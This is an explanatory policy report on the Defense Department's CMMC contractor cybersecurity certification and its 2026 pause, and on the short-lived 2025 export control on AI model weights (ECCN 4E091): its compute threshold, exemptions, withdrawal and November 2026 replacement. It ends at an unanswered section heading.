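The Defense Department's other response was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks compliance before a company wins a contract. GAO traces it directly to the 2019 audit, and Congress required a framework of this kind in a defense act passed that year. CMMC is meant to verify that contractors meet the security requirements they already had, and it adds almost no new ones for ordinary CUI.

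The first version of the Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, released in 2020, had five levels. After complaints about cost and complexity, the department announced a simpler three-level version in November 2021. It published the final rule in October 2024, and the requirements began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks, under the 2024 rule |
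|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic ones | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The company itself, or an accredited outside assessor if the CUI is defense related, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110, and 24 from SP 800-172 | DIBCAC, every three years |

The program manager who needs the work chooses the level based on how sensitive the information is. At every level, the company must affirm each year that it still complies. If a company trained a targeting model for the department and its weights were Controlled Technical Information, the rule pointed to an outside assessment at Level 2. Level 3 would have applied only if the manager had judged the weights critical.

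A company can get a conditional Level 2 certificate with 88 out of 110 points, as long as its gaps are not among those the rule treats as essential. It then has 180 days to close them. One gap the rule allows during that time is encryption that works but has not passed federal testing.

The outside assessors are private firms paid by the companies they assess. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit, accredits them under a contract with the department, and each must first pass a Level 2 assessment by DIBCAC. In January 2025 the inspector general found that the department had not made sure these firms met every condition before it authorized them.

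Capacity was another problem. GAO counted 92 authorized firms in December 2025, while the department had estimated in its rule that about 76,600 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment, more than 800 per firm. In an audit that ran from December 2024 to March 2026, GAO found that the department's plans covered six of the seven elements GAO looks for in a strategy but only partly addressed outside factors, such as a shortage of assessors. Officials said they could waive the requirement if serious problems arose. GAO replied that waivers would not solve the underlying problems and that frequent use could undermine the program. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation.

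GAO reviewed how the department planned CMMC but did not test contractors' networks, so its report cannot show whether certified companies protect CUI better than others.

### The pause of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 of CMMC, which would have introduced mandatory outside assessments on 10 November. Program offices may for now require only self-assessments at Level 1 or 2, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. Level 3 is on hold too. A memorandum to program managers ruled out new Level 3 assessments as well as new outside assessments at Level 2, as Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026) explains. (DoW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

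CMMC had faced long delays before, but HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026) notes that the department had never paused a scheduled phase after the revised program had entered contracts. The main reason the department gave for the pause was the burden on small businesses. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes a memorandum in which the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the program "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly.

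On 3 September the department made the pause binding on its contracting officers. They must remove outside assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts but leave the underlying security duties in place, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The 60-day review was due to end on 11 September. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Phase 2 was still paused when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November.

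The department has not said what will replace it. Officials declined to rule out cancelling CMMC altogether, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). In October, a task force set out possible short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* reports that these include clearer marking of CUI, a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171 and a narrower restart of Phase 2, and that the department had approved none of them.

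During the pause, a contractor holding weights marked as CUI must still follow SP 800-171 and meet the 72-hour deadline, and it is still liable for false claims. The department has gone back to relying mostly on the contractor's own account of its compliance, though it still plans to do some assessments itself. Some prime contractors may also require their subcontractors to be certified, regardless of the department's rules.

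### The case for outside checks

Defenders of CMMC point out that the department tried self-assessment first and that it went badly. Katie Arrington, who led development of the first version and later served as the department's chief information officer, opposes loosening the standard and argues for improving the program instead in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). The Cyber AB also wants to keep outside assessment while cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations, but it is not a neutral judge because its role depends on the program.

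Davies's main reply is that passing an assessment shows compliance at one moment. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she told a conference in September. This is a fair criticism of a certificate that lasts three years, but a self-assessment also shows compliance at only one moment, and the company has an interest in the result. The settlements suggest that some companies reported scores they could not support. Defenders of certification have less evidence of what it achieves, because Phase 2 never began and there is no record yet of how mandatory outside assessments would have affected the number of thefts.

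Accounts also differ on what contractors object to. Davies said that more than half of those who answered the department's request for comments favored a pause and some reform. Federal News Network obtained internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. According to Hive Systems' description of that reporting, respondents often complained about the costs of software, specialized systems and documentation, and about not knowing which information needed protection. Some objected to the price of outside assessments, but much of the rest of the complaints concerned the cost of meeting SP 800-171, which the companies had already been required to do for years.

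Many contractors have kept working toward CMMC certification despite the Phase 2 pause. In a survey by Redspin, a CMMC assessment firm, 78.2% of respondents were still working toward certification or already had it at Level 2, and 21.9% had delayed or slowed their efforts. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) also reports that only 10.6% of subcontractors said their prime contractors had paused CMMC requirements. Redspin has a commercial interest in certification, and companies that answer its survey may be more committed to certification than most.

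At the November hearing, small-business owners asked for better marking of CUI. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said contractors cannot protect information properly if the government has not identified it. Other witnesses described companies securing whole packages of data because a small part needed protection. Model weights could be easier to handle if an agency marks the file when it hands it over. A model that a contractor has fine-tuned on CUI is harder to handle than an engineering drawing because the contractor cannot separate the sensitive part from the rest.

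## What did the January 2025 export control on model weights cover?

Most of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also included ECCN 4E091, the first export control on AI model weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. Commerce never enforced it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms, so the rule itself is the only guide to how the control would have worked.

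A federal rule has a preamble, in which the agency explains its reasons, and regulatory text, which is the law. In this rule, the two differ on several points about weights, and the text governs where they do.

### The line at 10²⁶ operations

The entry covered the weights ("parameters" in its wording) of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

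BIS was worried about what models can do, but there was no agreed way to measure this, so it used compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. It relied on research showing that a model's performance depends largely on its number of parameters, the size of its training dataset and the compute used. Researchers disagree about whether to use extra compute for more parameters or more data, but they generally agree that, for a given architecture, more compute goes with better performance. Developers also decide how much compute to use before training begins, so a company would know in advance whether its next model would need export licenses. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

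BIS chose a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations because a lower one would have achieved little. Companies had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make threats to national security significantly easier to carry out. The main dangers BIS described were help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and with cyberattacks. The threshold was a forecast about the next generation of models, and BIS did not claim that a model's abilities change in any particular way at 10²⁶ operations.

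### How to count the operations

A technical note to the entry explains the count using a simple model with a single layer that connects every input to every output. With I inputs and O outputs, the layer has N = I × O weights. Running one training example through it takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, takes another 4N, so one example takes 6N operations in total and a dataset of D examples takes 6ND.

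The same formula gives a rough count for a large language model if each token (a word or part of a word) is treated as one example. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ is about 10²⁶. This assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token, but many large models use only some of them at a time, which lowers the operation count.

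A developer can also estimate the count from its hardware. Suppose it trains a model on 25,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that many laboratories used in 2023 and 2024, and each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. This is roughly 40% of the chip's advertised peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together the chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 116 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would take 29 days.

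Developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a fifth of the threshold, and the cluster of 25,000 chips would have needed about 23 days to reach it. Epoch puts Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which would have taken the same cluster almost a year and a half. Under 4E091, OpenAI could have sent GPT-4's weights abroad without a license, while xAI would have needed a license or an exception to send Grok-3's unless it had published them.

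The count included pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large general dataset, and all later training, such as fine-tuning. It excluded data collection and preparation. Experiments and abandoned training runs presumably did not count either, unless they contributed to the final weights.

### Models that learn from other models

If the rule had counted only a model's own training, a company could have trained a large model without exporting it, then used its output to train a much smaller one that it could export freely. Developers often use this technique, known as distillation, because the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability at much lower cost.

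The entry therefore had a rule for synthetic data, meaning data that another model generates. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it.

For example, a company might use 10²⁵ operations to train a small model, half of them on text generated by its own private model, which took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The small model's count would be more than 1.6 × 10²⁶, well over the 10²⁶ threshold. If the text came from an open-weight model instead, the company would add only the operations used to generate the text, and the small model would almost certainly stay below the threshold.

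Different versions of the same model counted as one source, so a developer could not avoid the 10% test by splitting data generation among them. If several private models together supplied the data, the developer added only the operations used to train the largest one, and no operation could count twice.

This rule closed an obvious loophole, but it could also have covered weak models. If a small model had learned to summarize emails from a large private model, all of the large model's training operations would have counted toward the small model's total, however little it had learned. That total would have made a harmless model look like one of the most powerful, though a company could still have asked for a license.

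### Why published weights were exempt

The entry did not apply to weights that their developer had published, because the EAR generally excludes published material. BIS would have had to change that exclusion to control open weights. Some developers release weights under licenses that restrict use or redistribution, and companies might have disagreed with BIS about whether those weights counted as published.

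BIS also gave policy reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It attributed the gap partly to compute and partly to closed developers' private improvements to their training methods. It thought the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. Small research groups can use them to study safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies can use them to build specialized products, such as many of the leading translation apps. Governments and independent researchers can examine an open model's dangers directly.

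Here the rule relied on *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. NTIA had found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government watch for growing risks instead. BIS cited the report both when it said it would not require licenses for open-weight models and when it said the government would keep monitoring them and consider what to do if the risks grew.

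The exemption for published weights created odd incentives. A developer would have needed a license to give its weights to one company in Brazil, and BIS would probably have refused it, but the developer could have published them for everyone, including that company, without a license. BIS essentially argued that nobody was publishing the weights of the most powerful models. Leading developers kept those weights secret for commercial reasons, so the exemption did little to weaken the control as long as their business depended on secrecy.

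The entry did not address weights that a thief posts online. The rule's conditions for overseas data centers protect only "intentional publication", which suggests that BIS did not intend a leak to have the same effect. But once anyone could download the weights, a license requirement would have done little to keep them from foreign governments.

### Fine-tuned versions of open models

The entry allowed some additional training so that developers could adapt open models without the results becoming controlled. A model derived from published weights remained exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The first threshold is from the regulatory text; the preamble gives it as 2 × 10²⁵.

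Suppose a company fine-tuned a published model that had been trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, using another 2 × 10²⁵. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would be over the threshold, but the company could export the result freely because its additional training was within the allowance. If it had used 3 × 10²⁵, it would have exceeded the allowance, and the entry would have covered its private version. That amount is far beyond ordinary fine-tuning, and is more than Epoch's estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

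The 25% figure is hard to apply because the rule refers to operations "defined in Note 2", and the entry has two notes numbered 2. One defines an operation, and the other concerns the compute needed to match the best open model. Depending on which note BIS meant, the allowance would have grown either with the model a company was adapting or with the best open model in the world.

A company that fine-tuned a controlled closed model got no such allowance. Its version inherited the original's operations and could only add to them.

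### The threshold could rise with open models

The second exemption tied the control to progress in open-weight models. The entry did not cover a model if training it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable published model using the most efficient published methods. Models would count as equally capable based on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In effect, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations or the estimated number needed to match that published model, whichever was larger.

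BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one could be downloaded for free. The control was meant to track the frontier, dropping closed models as open ones overtook them. It did not matter who published the open model. If a Chinese company had released one that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train even with efficient methods, American developers could have exported closed models trained with fewer operations without a license.

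Because the test compared training operations and not the models themselves, the exemption would not always have covered closed models less powerful than the best open one, although the preamble describes it that way. Suppose a company published a model as good as a closed one that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but an efficient developer could have matched the published model with 4 × 10²⁵. The exemption would have covered only models below 4 × 10²⁵, which were already below the ordinary threshold. The closed model would still have needed a license, even though an equally good one was openly available.

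The estimate also could not fall as training methods improved. BIS included this condition so that a model that had become exempt would not later be controlled again.

Exporters could classify their own models using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. They could also ask BIS for a ruling. Without published guidance, most companies would probably have needed a ruling, because estimating how cheaply someone else could reproduce an open model takes considerable expertise.

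### Who could receive controlled weights

The entry required a license to export controlled weights to any other country, reexport them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. A developer did not need a license to give its weights to another American company inside the United States, because the weights did not leave the country.

The main relief was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which let companies export without applying to BIS if they met the exception's terms. It covered recipients headquartered in the United States or in 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A subsidiary's ultimate parent company also had to be based in one of these places. Recipients could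 store the weights almost anywhere if the site met certain security conditions. The exception did not extend to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

No other license exception was available for these weights. Companies that did not qualify had to apply for a license, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant gave it a good reason not to. The preamble gives two reasons for being so strict. A terrorist group that obtained the weights of an advanced model could keep the model's full abilities permanently, and after one leak, further copying would be difficult to stop.

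The rule is inconsistent about which applications faced this presumption. One passage of the preamble applies it to every application for weights, while another applies it only to destinations outside the listed countries and presumes approval for the rest. Under the regulatory text, the presumption depends on where the recipient or its parent has its headquarters, and there is no presumption of approval for weights.

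The table follows the regulatory text for an American developer whose model was above the threshold.

| Recipient | Result |
|---|---|
| An American company inside the United States | No license needed |
| The developer's own data center in Japan | Exception AIA, if the site met the security conditions |
| The developer's own data center in India | Exception AIA, on the same terms |
| A French company's data center in Brazil | Exception AIA, on the same terms |
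| An Indian company in India | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| The London office of an Indian company | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| The developer's own data center in China | License needed, with no presumption in the text |
| Everyone, through publication | No license needed |

The rule depended much more on who controlled the weights than on where they were stored. American companies could serve customers from data centers across most of the world, while an Indian or Israeli company was unlikely to be allowed to hold the same weights even in London.

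This was stricter than the rule for chips. For countries that were neither on the list nor under an embargo, applications to export advanced chips had a presumption of approval up to a national quota, but weights had no such quota. BIS thought weights were the greater risk because people can copy them and send them anywhere instantly.

### Weights made outside the United States

Export controls usually apply to American goods and technology, but the rule also covered many models that foreign companies trained in their own countries. It did this through a foreign direct product rule, which lets BIS control some foreign-made items because their makers used American technology or equipment.

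The rule treated the computer cluster as the equipment that produced the weights. If a company outside the United States trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips or servers subject to American export controls, the weights were subject to them too. BIS argued that nobody could train at this scale without such hardware, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with American technology.

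The French company would then have needed BIS's permission to give its own weights to a company in Singapore. It could have shared them with a company from a listed country under the license exception. It could also have published them, because the exemption for published weights applied to foreign models as well.

The rule also covered versions of controlled weights that a developer had later fine-tuned or quantized, even if the developer used uncontrolled computers to do so. Quantizing means storing each weight less precisely to make the file smaller.

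BIS would have had difficulty enforcing this part against an unwilling government. In theory, the rule would have bound a Chinese laboratory that trained a large model on smuggled Nvidia chips, but BIS had no obvious way to find out where the laboratory sent the weights. Companies in friendly countries were more exposed to enforcement because they needed continued access to American chips. When BIS removed 4E091 in 2026, it also removed the foreign direct product rule and License Exception AIA, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

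### The warning to cloud providers

A foreign company can train a model on chips rented from a cloud provider, possibly one in the United States, and receive the weights when training finishes. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service is not subject to export controls, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). (BIS departed from this position for some overseas data centers in November 2026.) The 2025 rule instead focused on the resulting weights.

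It did so by adding a "red flag" to BIS's guidance for exporters, which lists warning signs that should make a company ask more questions. The new red flag applied when a provider helped train a model above the threshold for a customer that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the warning risked liability for aiding and abetting an illegal export.

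The preamble's typical case is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. If an American cloud provider trains a model in Virginia and transfers the weights to the subsidiary in California, the weights have not left the country. The subsidiary could then send them to its parent in a few minutes, and the provider would be the only other company that knew the model existed.

The red flag did not ban the service, and a customer could lie. The rule was stricter for companies that obtained chips abroad under its new terms. Buyers that used License Exception AIA had to certify that they would not, without authorization, rent the chips to companies from outside the listed countries for training models above the threshold. Overseas data centers with BIS's validated status faced a similar ban, but they could fine-tune a controlled model using up to 25% of the operations used to train it originally.

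### Foreign staff and users abroad

The entry classified weights as technology rather than software, so deemed exports could have been a serious problem for American laboratories, which employ many foreign researchers.

The rule avoided most of this by exempting "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or another listed country. The employee's nationality did not matter, so a Chinese citizen on the staff of a San Francisco laboratory could have worked with its weights without a license. The preamble describes the exemption as covering anyone such a company employs, but the regulations define permanent regular employees more narrowly, roughly as people employed for at least a year and certain long-term contract workers. Summer interns and visiting academics might therefore have needed licenses. A company headquartered in any other country would have had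 no exemption, even for staff at a laboratory in California.

The exemption made the rule much easier for American developers to comply with. It also meant that the rule barely limited which foreign employees could see the weights, so preventing insider theft was mostly left to the companies.

The rule also did not restrict use through an application programming interface (API). Customers abroad could query a controlled model without limit because they received only its answers, while the weights stayed on the developer's computers. BIS presented this as a way to share the benefits of advanced models worldwide while keeping the weights under control.

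An API lets outsiders collect a model's answers and train their own model on them. The synthetic data rule would have applied if those answers accounted for more than 10% of the new model's training operations. The new model's developer would then have had to add the closed model's training operations to its own, usually without any way of knowing that number. If the combined total passed the threshold, the new weights could have needed a license too. This would have made compliance harder for companies that wanted to follow the rules, but it would not have stopped anyone from collecting the answers.

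### How well does compute track capability?

Compute is still a reasonable guide to the difference between generations of models. Grok-3 used more than 20 times as much compute as GPT-4, by Epoch's figures, and was clearly the more capable model. A developer can also calculate compute before training begins, whereas benchmarks can only measure a finished model and may miss abilities that nobody thought to test.

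Training compute is much less reliable for comparing models that are close in scale. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of training, so models trained at a fixed threshold become more capable each year. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, an earlier model that was weaker on most tests. By 2026 a skilled developer could probably build a model below 10²⁶ operations that outperformed many of the models above that threshold when BIS wrote the rule.

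Training compute also leaves out much of what now makes models useful. Many recent models reason at length before answering, and they do better with more time. The computing power they use to do this did not count toward the threshold. The reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason this way, by rewarding successful answers, did count as later training.

The control was designed for the largest general models and offered little protection against small, specialized ones that could be dangerous. In the preamble, BIS warns that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could help people without expertise make weapons. Such models usually need far less compute than general-purpose ones, so most would have remained well below the threshold.

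BIS could have reduced some of these errors by revising the threshold regularly. But the rule's only automatic adjustment could raise the threshold, not lower it. As training became more efficient, the entry would have missed more and more capable models, and BIS would have needed a new rule to cover them.

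## Why was the export control on model weights withdrawn?

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the January rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind all of it, including ECCN 4E091. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The announcement did not change the regulations. BIS planned to publish a formal notice in the Federal Register and write a replacement rule later, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS took another eighteen months to do both.

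### The reasons BIS gave in 2025

According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said in its press release that the January AI Diffusion Rule unnecessarily burdened industry, caused tension with trading partners relegated to "second-tier" status, and "stifled American innovation". None of these complaints singled out the control on weights. The "second-tier" complaint was mainly about chips, because a country's tier determined how many it could buy, though the same list of favored countries also determined whose companies could receive weights without a license.

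Kessler promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, Mondaq reports. BIS had similarly said in January that it wanted a "trusted technology ecosystem" that adversaries could not enter, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The two administrations seem to have disagreed more about how many countries to trust than about the goal.

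BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement, covering Chinese-designed chips such as Huawei's Ascend, the diversion of American chips, and companies that help train models for Chinese firms. In the third, BIS warned that supplying chips or services to a cloud provider for such training was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, but it did not require a license for the resulting weights.

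### Objections to the chip quotas and to the weights control

Most of the opposition concerned chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, a 2025 commentary by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, notes that Iceland, Israel and much of the European Union and Eastern Europe could not freely buy American AI chips under the rule and had no clear path to better treatment. Chipmakers led the public campaign against the rule. Companies with data center projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India also lobbied for its repeal because it limited how much computing capacity they could install there and how they could use that capacity.

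Few objections address the weights control itself. One is in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that calls the policing of weights on servers around the world "a classic central-planning overreach". Gayed wrote it after the repeal and was discussing the prospects for Nvidia's shares, so it is weak evidence of BIS's reasons in 2025.

A more serious concern is free speech. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. The article came out more than a year after BIS stopped enforcement. Its argument also has less force against 4E091 than against a control on open models, because 4E091 exempted published weights.

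The control probably attracted little opposition because it restricted companies little. BIS believed in January 2025 that no existing model met the threshold, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. Grok-3, released in February, may have met it, since Epoch's estimate for the model is well above the threshold. But even for models above the threshold, the rule let American developers serve foreign customers through an API, store weights in their own data centers in most countries and employ foreign researchers. The chip quotas, by contrast, threatened sales and construction projects that companies had already planned.

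BIS seems to have withdrawn the control on model weights mainly because it was in the same rule as the chip quotas. BIS could have withdrawn the quotas and kept the weights control, 4E091, perhaps with a different list of countries. It did not publicly explain why it chose not to.

### The case for keeping the control

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determined that the rule's controls were necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. Its reported reasons for abandoning them four months later were about the controls' drawbacks, and did not include a finding that a foreign government's possession of advanced weights was less dangerous than BIS had thought.

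In *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, MacKenzie quotes a defense of the rule by Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on technology policy. Carson said the rule had kept chips and "powerful model weights" from both adversaries and their trading partners. This overstates what the rule had achieved, because companies did not yet have to comply with its main requirements. But his point about trading partners is a good reason to control exports of weights to more countries than China, because a company in a third country could copy the weights for any number of buyers.

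Sheppard Mullin's commentary makes a different argument, about cloud computing. In October 2023 BIS said it was worried that Chinese companies could rent the advanced chips they were not allowed to buy, but its chip controls did not clearly cover rentals. 4E091 let BIS address this indirectly, because a cloud provider could be liable for an unlicensed export of the finished weights.

Removing the entry ended both the license requirement and the provider's liability. Sheppard Mullin concluded that the loophole had reopened and that BIS had discarded a flawed but working rule before replacing it. The May 2025 guidance narrowed the loophole by asking chip sellers to look more closely at cloud providers, though this was weaker than a license requirement.

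### Eighteen months in force but unenforced

A federal agency has to amend the Code of Federal Regulations to repeal a regulation, and a press release does not do that. Many of the headlines that said BIS had "rescinded" the rule in May 2025 were therefore legally wrong. From 15 May 2025 to 19 November 2026, the rule's text still required a license to send covered weights to a company in India, but BIS had promised not to punish anyone who sent them without one.

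Opponents could do little to challenge the decision in court. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), federal courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's export-control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency that suspends a rule without following proper procedure.

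A promise not to enforce protected exporters less than a repeal would have, because BIS could have withdrawn the promise at any time. Even a repeal does not necessarily excuse earlier violations. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for violating a price regulation that the government had since revoked. The government generally has five years to seek export penalties, so a later administration could in theory pursue a company that exported covered weights during the gap. The company would have a strong defense, because it had relied on BIS's public announcement.

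BIS's treatment of cloud computing gives exporters reason to be wary of informal assurances. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In November 2026 it declared that a 2023 chip control had always covered some of these arrangements, such as a Chinese company using more than half of a foreign data center's computing power. It told companies that had violated the control to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's claims about past arrangements as "significant but contestable".

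The gap also caused confusion about the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Some provisions had added earlier BIS guidance to the regulations, and Morrison Foerster notes that it was unclear whether companies should still treat those provisions as valid.

The administration did not object to every control on models. In June 2026, while 4E091 was still in the regulations, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a license to export two named models, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

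### The removal of November 2026

BIS released the replacement rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on publication four days later. According to Gayed, the rule deleted 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights, the red flag for cloud providers, the license requirement for weights and the regulations' definition of "model weights". Weights that no other entry covers are now EAR99, so a company can send them to most foreign recipients without a license. Restrictions on blacklisted companies and on uses such as weapons development still apply.

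The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the repeal as a formality. In the rule's summary, it wrote that the changes formalized the rescission announced in May 2025, and it gave no separate reason for dropping the weights control. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions neither weights nor the AI Diffusion Rule. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order now requires agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".)

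According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the Biden administration's license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. By November 2026 it had therefore decided which parts of the old rule to keep, and it dropped the weights control. The officials who wrote the new rule were mainly concerned with chips. According to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it at all.

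The new rule restricts chips and the remote use of chips. Its main provision requires a license to export advanced chips to a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A data center that starts serving such customers later also needs a license. The rule also requires a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its parent company is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files monthly reports.

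### Can controls on chips replace a control on weights?

BIS could argue that a weights file is useless without hardware, so limiting Chinese companies' access to chips also limits what they could do with American weights. It did not give this reason for dropping 4E091, but it wrote that the new rule prevents the use of chips at a scale suitable for "training or running" advanced models.

This chip threshold restricts training much more effectively than it restricts running a model. BIS set it at 12 million units of total processing performance, its measure of chips' computing power. That is about 757 Nvidia H100 chips, according to calculations in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a cluster of that size would need more than ten years of training to reach 4E091's threshold.

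Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. Two servers with eight H100s each can hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights in memory. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run more than 40 copies of such a model without triggering the new license requirement. That could be plenty for a research laboratory or an intelligence agency, though not enough to serve millions of customers. The control on chips is a poor substitute for a control on weights if the main concern is a foreign government obtaining a finished American model.

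The new rule also leaves open part of the cloud loophole that 4E091 had addressed. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes that the old red flag applied to cloud providers in the United States. The new rule covers only data centers abroad, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported. A foreign company can still train a model at a data center in Virginia and, if no other restriction applies, send the weights home without a license.

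The new rule comes closest to regulating models when a data center's non-Chinese customer trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. The computing power the customer uses then counts toward the threshold, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. An American developer that trained a model in the United States and sent the weights to a company in Shanghai would not need a license under this provision.

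### Would Congress restore the control?

The Remote Access Security Act, the bill most closely connected with the new rule, would let Commerce restrict foreign adversaries' use of American technology, including AI chips, through cloud services, but it would not restore the control on weights. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the power to impose all of the new rule without it. BIS's authority to control weights would probably be easier to defend, since the EAR already cover exports of technology.

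The ENFORCE Act, which a House committee approved in May 2024, would have given Commerce explicit authority to control exports of AI systems, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Later that month Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban exports of AI technology to China. His bill would presumably cover weights, but it would not create a worldwide license requirement like the one in 4E091.

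BIS could bring the entry back without a new law. It created 4E091 under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is still in force, and could issue another rule that takes effect on publication. It is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so supporters of a weights control can still ask for one.

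## What happened when Commerce put export controls on two named models in June 2026?

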